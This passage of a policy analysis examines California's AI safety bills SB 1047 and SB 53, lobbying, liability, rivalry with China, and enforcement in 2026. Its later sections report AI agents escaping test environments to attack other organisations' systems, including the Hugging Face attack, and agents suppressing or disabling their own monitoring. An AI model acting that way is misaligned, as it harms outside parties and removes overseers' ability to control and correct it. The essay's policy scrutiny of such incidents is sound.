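Rivalry with China became much more prominent between Newsom's two decisions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model designed to reason through problems step by step. Opponents of regulation could now point to a famous Chinese competitor close to the frontier, with an open model that American startups might choose. In July the White House published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the Race*.

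OpenAI made the argument to Newsom more forcefully that summer. In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, said that companies in China were unlikely to obey American state laws and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. PYMNTS, reporting on the letter, noted that China's progress had become a common point in American debates on AI policy.

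Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the date of that letter, even though the objection about China had become stronger since 2024. If the danger from China had been enough to rule out state safety rules, he should have been less willing to sign a bill in 2025 than in 2024.

This is weaker evidence against the objection than it first seems, because the harm the objection predicts depends on both how close the race is and how much a law slows developers. R1 suggested the race was close, but SB 53 dropped most of the duties that could have caused delay. Even someone who took the threat from China very seriously could have signed a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents, several of which they already published. Lehane complained about inconsistent standards and asked for another way to comply, but he did not tell Newsom to reject all safety rules.

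SB 53 therefore shows that a close race with China does not block a light disclosure law. Newsom's stated reasons suggest that he would have vetoed SB 1047 even if China had been far behind, since his complaints about the bill's thresholds and lack of evidence had nothing to do with China, though SB 53 can't confirm this.

### If rivalry with China eased

Better relations with China would probably make it somewhat easier to pass binding rules on American developers. Lehane's complaint was about relative burdens, so it would be much weaker if Chinese developers had to meet similar duties and outsiders could check that they did. Members of Congress such as Lofgren and Eshoo, who thought that SB 1047 was against the national interest, would also have one less reason to oppose a strict bill. Companies could no longer tell legislators that every month spent on safety gives China a month's advantage.

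But most of the resistance to SB 1047 had other sources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the groups in NetChoice's letter opposed it without mentioning China, and presumably would have opposed it even if China had no AI industry. The trade coalition's warning about "other countries" could apply to any competitor. Even without Chinese competition, California would compete with Texas for companies, and American developers would compete with one another.

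Less rivalry with China might even remove some support for regulation. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported SB 53 because Americans need to trust AI "for America to win the AI race". Legislators who care little about AI safety may still vote for rules that protect American models from Chinese spies.

The federal campaign against state laws continued to cite the AI race. The executive order of December 2025 described the country as competing with its adversaries for supremacy in AI. California's officials denied that its laws threatened American leadership. The California Attorney General (2025) had told congressional leaders in November that sensible state regulation could coexist with "global leadership", and cited the same count of top AI companies as Newsom's veto message. That count shows that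 regulation had not driven the industry out, but it can't show the effects of SB 53, which was not yet in force.

In 2026 OpenAI became much more willing to accept state rules, although nothing suggests that it had stopped worrying about China. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to require developers to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments, according to Nair (2026). Newsom has since signed SB 813. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

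OpenAI most likely changed its position because of the Hugging Face attack, which had embarrassed the company a month before its first request. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI wanted costly rules because they would protect it from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might be necessary anyway. In either case, OpenAI accepted more regulation while the race with China was still on.

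The first formal sign of an easing came on 25 September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such talks don't bind developers in either country, and rivals often keep competing while they talk. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed their voluntary accord, so the dialogue did not immediately lead the White House to support binding rules.

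A lasting agreement with China would probably matter most for strict federal rules, such as a power to delay the release of a dangerous model. Such rules deliberately slow developers, which gives a legislator who believes the US is racing China a real reason to hesitate. An agreement would matter much less for disclosure laws like SB 53, which California passed while the rivalry was growing. A better test of the China objection would be a new bill with SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, introduced after China had accepted a similar limit. If the companies that cited China in 2024 still opposed the bill, their other objections must have been enough to make them oppose it.

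## The view that liability and lobbying decided the outcomes

Many supporters of SB 1047 thought one objection lay behind all the others. According to Lovely, AI companies mostly don't want regulation and especially don't want to pay for harm their models cause. He writes that they can't say so openly, so they make other arguments.

According to this view, large developers fought SB 1047 because it would have made them answerable in court, and they had enough influence over Newsom to stop it. Either of these claims could be true without the other. A company might fear lawsuits but have no influence over a governor, and a well-connected investor might get a veto for reasons unrelated to liability.

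### What Wiener dropped and what he kept

SB 53 kept SB 1047's general approach to disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the duty of reasonable care, the audits, the shutdown duty and the Board of Frontier Models. Wiener ended one social media message announcing his July 2025 amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That was slightly too strong, because injured people can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but it shows that he thought his audience was worried about liability.

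Most of the dropped provisions would have let an outsider judge a company's precautions, while the surviving ones mainly require disclosure. Companies therefore seem to have resisted outside judgement more than disclosure. This resistance goes beyond fear of lawsuits, since the board could not have made anyone pay damages.

Opposition also shrank once these duties were gone. San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists nine opponents of SB 53, four of which were open to a further amended version. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because SB 53 had contained its main duties for only two months by then. But if the industry had objected equally to rules of every kind, more of it would probably have opposed SB 53.

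The complaints changed too. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents now talked about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. It says they raised these complaints mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, but doesn't name its sources for this.

This evidence supports the claim about motive, with some limits. Wiener dropped several duties at once, so the text doesn't show which one companies disliked most. Anthropic's 2024 proposal included shared liability, so not every large developer wanted to avoid liability altogether. Opponents also didn't hide their concern. Li and the National Venture Capital Association both objected to liability in public, and Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes Andreessen Horowitz complaining of "civil and in some cases criminal liability".

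### Whether developers should be liable

Fortune (2024) reports that Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who campaigned against SB 1047, said after the veto, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." His arguments against the bill could be right even if they served his interests.

The principled case against liability starts from how general these models are. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner can ask a model the same question, and the developer often cannot tell them apart. If the developer must pay for the harm the poisoner does, it is safer to refuse both. A court would not weigh the teacher's loss against that harm, because the loss would never come up in a lawsuit. Across millions of users, such losses could exceed the harm that the refusals prevent.

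Opponents could also object that courts would set standards before scientists had agreed on any. There is no settled way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. After a disaster, when the danger looks obvious, a jury would have to decide what a careful company should have done. One verdict might then lead the whole industry to center its practices on whatever failed in that case.

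The objection that developers can't foresee every misuse is much stronger against strict liability than against SB 1047. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. SB 1047 required reasonable care, which doesn't mean foreseeing every use, and it named the main harms that developers had to look for. Because the science is immature, legislators may also have reason to prefer liability to detailed regulation. If they don't know which safeguards work, they can let the company choose, since it knows its own model best, and make it pay if it chose carelessly.

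Liability works less well when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe from 3% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected $25 million in harm, so a company that would have to pay the full $1 billion has good reason to buy it. But a company with only $200 million in assets can't lose more than that. The safeguard saves it just $5 million in expected damages, so it will be tempted to do without. This is an argument for adding duties that apply before any harm occurs, as SB 1047 would have done.

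San Francisco Public Press makes a related complaint about SB 53, dividing the maximum fine of $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is somewhat misleading because the fine is a penalty for breaking the act, not compensation for the victims.

### What the lobbying records show

The claim about power needs different evidence, starting with lobbying spending. The table shows what companies disclosed spending on state lobbying, as reported by the Los Angeles Times and CalMatters, including the latter's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

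| Who | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook together | January–June 2024 | Nearly $800,000 |
| Google | July–September 2024 | $10.7 million |
| Meta | July–September 2024 | Nearly $366,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Nearly $140,000 |
| Meta | 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | 2025 | Over $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2025 | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Over $200,000 |
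| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $155,000 |

None of these figures is for SB 1047 or SB 53 alone. Google's $10.7 million covers the weeks when SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it, but Google paid $9.75 million of that to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies fund journalism. The remaining $950,000 or so covered lobbying on more than 30 bills and lobbying of the governor's office and several agencies. Wiener himself told CalMatters that Google's effort against SB 1047 in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company opposed the bill more on social media.

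OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, KQED reports. Its lobbying spending that year was less than 0.03% of the roughly $540 million that CalMatters counted for all lobbying of the state government.

Disclosed spending leaves out a good deal of the campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Transformer also found that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill itself or belonged to a trade group that did. Membership alone proves little, since Anthropic was on that list and later came close to endorsing the bill. Zoe Lofgren also personally lobbied state lawmakers, SiliconANGLE (2024) reports, which no company would have had to disclose.

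### Friends, donors and members of Congress

The best-documented connection between the campaign and Newsom is Jason Kinney. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Andreessen Horowitz hired him as a lobbyist. Transformer supported the bill, but the Los Angeles Times had already reported Kinney's closeness to the governor in 2020. Its article *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* described him as both an adviser to Newsom and a lobbyist whom companies paid to influence Newsom's staff. Newsom had gone to Kinney's birthday dinner during the pandemic.

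Newsom also had friends and donors throughout the industry. Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding, and Marc Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his eldest child. The Los Angeles Times counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom fight a recall election. One of them was Ron Conway, an investor long active in San Francisco politics.

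Conway's part in the veto is harder to establish. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, which appears to be a Politico article reposted by meetrajeshwar, lists him among the investors who fought the bill and says he pledged to work with Newsom on AI rules after the veto. Transformer says he "reportedly lobbied hard" but names no source. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, says he "apparently" lobbied against it and that Newsom owed him favours. Its writer says he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. Conway's investments don't settle the question, because Transformer says he owned stakes in both OpenAI, which fought the bill, and Anthropic, which came round to it. He had also supported Wiener.

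An opinion article in The Guardian, which the bill's co-sponsor Encode republished, says that Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the first three names on the letter asking for a veto, had together received more than $4 million from the industry over their careers, including nearly $1 million from Google. It adds that an Andreessen Horowitz partner was the first to publish the letter. Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in four technology companies. Her spokesperson replied that she owns no stocks and has no advance knowledge of the transactions.

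These are real conflicts of interest but weak evidence about this bill. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these totals normally combine gifts from employees and company political committees. Whatever their views on SB 1047, members who represent Silicon Valley would collect a lot of this money and hear from many voters who work in technology.

### The campaign for the bill

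Supporters also lobbied. The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and over a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, asked Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk's support was useful because he was hard to portray as an enemy of technology, although he owned an AI company.

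Opponents said the bill's supporters had interests too. Pirate Wires reported in July 2024 that Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had also co-founded an AI safety compliance company. A law requiring audits might have brought such a company customers. Astral Codex Ten says Hendrycks later gave away about $20 million in equity to end the dispute. The policy analyst Dean Ball doubted that the actors who backed the bill had much interest in catastrophic risk and thought they disliked AI in general. Dismissing arguments because the people making them had interests would rule out a good part of both campaigns.

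### Why access does not prove influence

Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if Kinney had never called, because he had long admired the industry. He published a book in 2013 urging governments to adopt new technology, and he has said that his interest in politics came partly from a city rule that made him put a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. Companies hire a governor's friends because they expect the friends to be heard, but they also more easily befriend a governor who already agrees with them.

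Despite the same connections, Newsom signed the limits on addictive feeds and, in 2022, a children's online privacy law. When NetChoice sued to block the privacy law, he complained to technology executives in person.

A company's payment to a charity at an official's request doesn't show that the company controls the official. In 2025 Meta gave $1,245,000 to nonprofit organisations at the request of California officials, including Newsom, whose spokesperson said such payments don't influence his decisions. Google made one payment of this kind that year, $10,000 at the request of Scott Wiener, who was then writing a bill to regulate the company.

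But a governor can also give way without anyone asking him to. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said in the reposted article that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for a politician with an eye on the presidency. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, pointed to the state budget, which depends heavily on income tax from people who get rich in technology. This kind of pressure wouldn't appear in a lobbying report and would exist even without lobbyists, so it isn't quite what people mean when they say that lobbying killed the bill.

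A record of Newsom leaning towards signing and then changing his mind after a particular conversation would be stronger evidence, but none has come to light. His remark that such a decision depends on the last person to call suggests that he could be persuaded, but supporters were calling him too.

### What the polls found

Most people supported the bill when pollsters described it to them. Fortune reported that in a September 2024 YouGov poll, nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it. The Guardian article cites six California polls that gave arguments for and against the bill, and all found strong majorities in favour. In August, at least 80% of Californian voters supported making developers liable if they caused a catastrophe after failing to take appropriate safety measures. The article acknowledges that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all of these surveys.

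Opponents published their own poll, and the two sides argued about its wording. Astral Codex Ten calls the poll biased for building opponents' criticisms into its question, which it parodies as asking people whether they support a "HORRIBLE BILL" that will devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy.

A sympathetic polling organisation then worked with an opponent on a version that put the case against the bill more fairly. This poll, in September, found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%, with support from both parties and from technology workers. It deserves the most weight because a critic helped write it. Support was lower than in the polls with wording more favourable to the bill, which suggests that wording explains some of the difference, though the questions also differed in other ways.

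The polls make it hard to argue that Newsom was following public opinion, but they are weaker evidence that he was following donors, since he could have vetoed the bill out of conviction. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it, and few vote on such issues, so investors angered by a signature would likely have remembered it longer than voters would remember a veto.

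They also show that liability was one of the bill's most popular parts. Wiener left it out of SB 53 anyway, so public opinion doesn't explain that change.

### Why Newsom signed in 2025

Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September suggests that the industry could not simply tell him what to veto. Trade groups still opposed the bill, and Meta spent more on lobbying in Sacramento that year than in any year since it began lobbying there in 2010. Newsom was also still on good terms with the industry, and had spoken at Google's offices in August.

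The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes this point in its headline. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicted that he was more likely to accept a bill limited to transparency. The center was a sponsor of SB 1047 and had good reason to understand why that bill failed.

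This explanation is also compatible with lobbying, which may have changed the text of SB 53 rather than the governor's decision to sign it. Companies that can get audit requirements removed from a bill have much less reason to seek a veto. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with him in 2024 while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature.

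Who asked for each cut is unknown. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had made individual edits. San Francisco Public Press later reported that when reporters asked for records, a legislative committee cited a legal exemption and withheld any direct communication with Wiener's office. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis, which attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns, is good evidence that the opponents had influence, but not that they dictated the text.

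The report by Newsom's own expert group gave him some political cover, which helps to explain why he was comfortable signing a bill. But the group had recommended third-party evaluation, so its report would have given him just as much cover for a tougher bill. The report therefore doesn't explain why the audits in the July version had to be removed before he signed.

A split in the industry explains less than it seems to, because part of the industry also favored the earlier bill. Gizmodo wrote that at least part of the industry was giving Newsom the green light "this time", but Musk had supported SB 1047, and Anthropic had thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's endorsement was firmer in 2025, but the bigger change was that several of the loudest opponents went quiet, probably because SB 53 imposed weaker duties.

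The politics had also changed. In 2024 Newsom had to choose between senior members of his party and a state senator. By 2025 a Republican president favoured lighter regulation, so a Democrat with national ambitions could gain from supporting stricter rules. This is plausible, but critics had also used ambition to explain the veto, and an explanation that fits both decisions equally well deserves some suspicion.

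Weaker duties therefore seem to be the most important of the four. Newsom could plausibly have signed SB 53 in 2024 without the report or a new president. He seems much less likely to have signed SB 1047 in 2025, even with both, because his office took part in talks that ended with the removal of one of that bill's main features.

### Political committees and the 2026 elections

The industry has since put much more money into elections. In July 2025 Meta moved $20 million into a new committee to support Californian candidates who favour fewer AI rules. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, which had over $9.5 million left at the end of the year. *California's newly signed AI law*, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million nationally to two super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections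 as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The campaign group Tech Oversight put the industry's super PAC money at $190 million in 2026.

Spending on federal AI lobbying also grew, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by early 2026, senior White House officials regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect AI companies.

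Some of the new lobbying money comes from Anthropic, which wants regulation. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent nearly $2 million in the next quarter, partly on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, far more than either company.

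Such sums can influence legislators without deciding a single election. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators see the "war chest" and worry about facing it themselves. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant, thought the $39 million that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent on Californian politics in 2025 was not a huge amount for a statewide contest. Newsom had less to fear from the state committees than legislators did, since California was about to elect a new governor. Meta's $20 million was already in place when he signed SB 53. He later signed SB 813 too, but OpenAI had endorsed that bill, so his signature is weak evidence of whether he would defy a united industry.

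## SB 53 in force and the state laws that followed

When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, SB 53 had been in force for just over eight months. In that time, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Illinois had also required independent audits, less than a year after Wiener removed them from SB 53.

### What California has set up

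The California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The page doesn't give the number of reports received. SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists can't get them through a records request.

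The first published figures are due in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). They may not reveal much, because the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from publishing anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The office has another reason to leave out detail: so few companies train frontier models that readers might recognise one from an anonymous account of an incident.

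The California Department of Technology is reviewing SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It took public comments until 1 June 2026 and must send its recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. If a federal law defines these terms, the department must follow those definitions as far as they suit SB 53's purposes. The department can't change the compute threshold on its own, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the question of whether it can persuade legislators to change it.

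Each large developer publishes its safety framework on its own website, and the state's page on the act doesn't list them. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which, like Anthropic's safety policy, is older than the law. The law should therefore mainly affect whether these companies keep their promises.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this category required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 had made the commitments in such frameworks legally binding a month before the release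 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had found no such autonomy in its tests. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

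The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, found nothing ambiguous in the wording.

The legal question is probably whether OpenAI clarified its framework or changed it. The company gave its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with the model. If that interpretation was a fair clarification, OpenAI had complied. If it materially changed what the framework required, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A vague framework helps the company in such a dispute, because the law excuses wrong statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required auditors to check for this kind of vagueness.

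The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

Calvin and Johnston made a similar complaint in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. They told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI model involved seemed to have reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework. The framework requires OpenAI to have specific safeguards in place before developing a model further at that level. If Calvin and Johnston were right and the safeguards were missing, the state could fine OpenAI without showing that the attack had injured anyone.

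### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

Several times in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Most of these events probably fell outside SB 53's four-part definition of a critical safety incident, even though they seem to be the kind of event an incident-reporting law is meant to cover.

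| What a developer must report | Whether the known break-ins fit |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
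| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable for some of them |

CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the law also covers deception. Still, a model that escapes by exploiting a software flaw has not obviously deceived anyone. The law's exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, since it applies only to tests designed to provoke deception.

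A later disclosure fits better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even here, the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

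Newsom's office seems to have doubted that the law covered the attack. In his executive order of 18 September, he asked for proposals to extend the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily, because it included critical failures of controls that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

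The public does not know whether any developer reported these incidents to the state. A company may have reported one as a precaution or concluded that it had no duty to. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the two companies involved announced it.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and soon served OpenAI with a subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

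He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* identifies two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law. Neither that article nor the Los Angeles Times and Associated Press reports mention a claim under SB 53.

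Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause lets him ask only for a fine, but under the two claims he can ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits. He also doesn't have to prove that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so in principle he could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his claim under that law.

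The fines Bonta seeks are much smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Whatever the count, the orders Bonta wants would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

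CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI's account, and International Business Times UK cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

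The suit bears on the 2024 argument about liability. Wiener left SB 1047's duty of reasonable care out of SB 53, but the state is now asking a court to find that OpenAI's testing was dangerously careless under general law. If Bonta wins, developers may face some of the outside judgement they fought, but only after an incident and without a statute that sets out their duties. A loss would give supporters of SB 1047 a better argument that existing law was not enough.

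### Gaps in the whistleblower rules

An employee is often the only person outside management who knows that a company has broken its own framework. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press) that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

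SB 53's special whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who builds products, not safety tests, and notices that an AI agent has switched off its own monitoring. California's general whistleblower law would protect a report of lawbreaking, but the monitoring failure might be dangerous without being illegal. A contractor who runs tests for the company is in a similar position, even if the tests concern catastrophic risk. Calling the protection an "illusion" is still too strong, because SB 53 covers the safety staff, who are the most likely to see evidence of such risks.

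The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That September, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and some of his former colleagues agreed with him.

### Whether disclosure has worked

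The limits on whistleblower protection matter more because the state has no other routine way to check on companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The group's prediction looks right so far, since the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from outsiders who had read what OpenAI published.

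Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The result depends heavily on the principles chosen, and a disclosure law will score badly on principles that call for more than disclosure. Reason Foundation had the opposite worry, that large developers might file their regular summaries of internal risk as a formality, even when nothing had changed, and bury the useful information.

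The fullest defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors. Like the governor's experts in 2025, it defends disclosure mainly as a source of evidence for later laws. Brookings similarly called disclosure the "information infrastructure" that future policy will need.

Ziosi and her co-authors also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. That is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 53, under which the state receives reports and can seek fines but has no auditors or right to inspect. Ziosi and her co-authors seem to recognise the problem, because they say California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They call the law a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last.

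After working on the report, three contributors joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group whose principles SB 53 follows, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Michael Chen, another author, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar was partly assessing his own ideas, and his new employer had supported SB 53. But the report also asks for more oversight of companies like Anthropic, so it goes beyond defending what the industry already accepts.

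John Bailey makes a shorter version of the case in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason not to write particular safety tests into a statute, but it is a weaker reason to leave out independent audits, because an auditor can check a company against a framework that the company itself updates.

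The evidence from 2026 only partly supports the defenders. SB 53 gave the Midas Project a published framework to cite and made OpenAI's alleged lapse a possible breach of law. But most of what the public knows about the break-ins came from the companies' own announcements, reports by outside investigators and the attorney general's inquiry. Officials may have learned a good deal from the reports filed with the state under SB 53, but nobody outside the government can check this yet.

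### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would also have required them to disclose safety practices and report incidents. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says New York planned fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and wanted companies to report potential risks of serious harm before any incident.

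Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to closely resemble SB 53. The amended act has no ban on release. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

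Hochul and Newsom both faced a bill that would have banned some releases, and both ended up signing a law that relies on disclosure. This makes it less likely that the veto of SB 1047 depended on something specific to Newsom, such as his friendship with a particular lobbyist. But the two decisions aren't independent, because by December Hochul could copy a law that California had already passed, and companies that dislike laws that differ from state to state had a good reason to ask her to.

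### Compulsory audits in Illinois, optional ones in California

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Like the laws in California and New York, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it also requires annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

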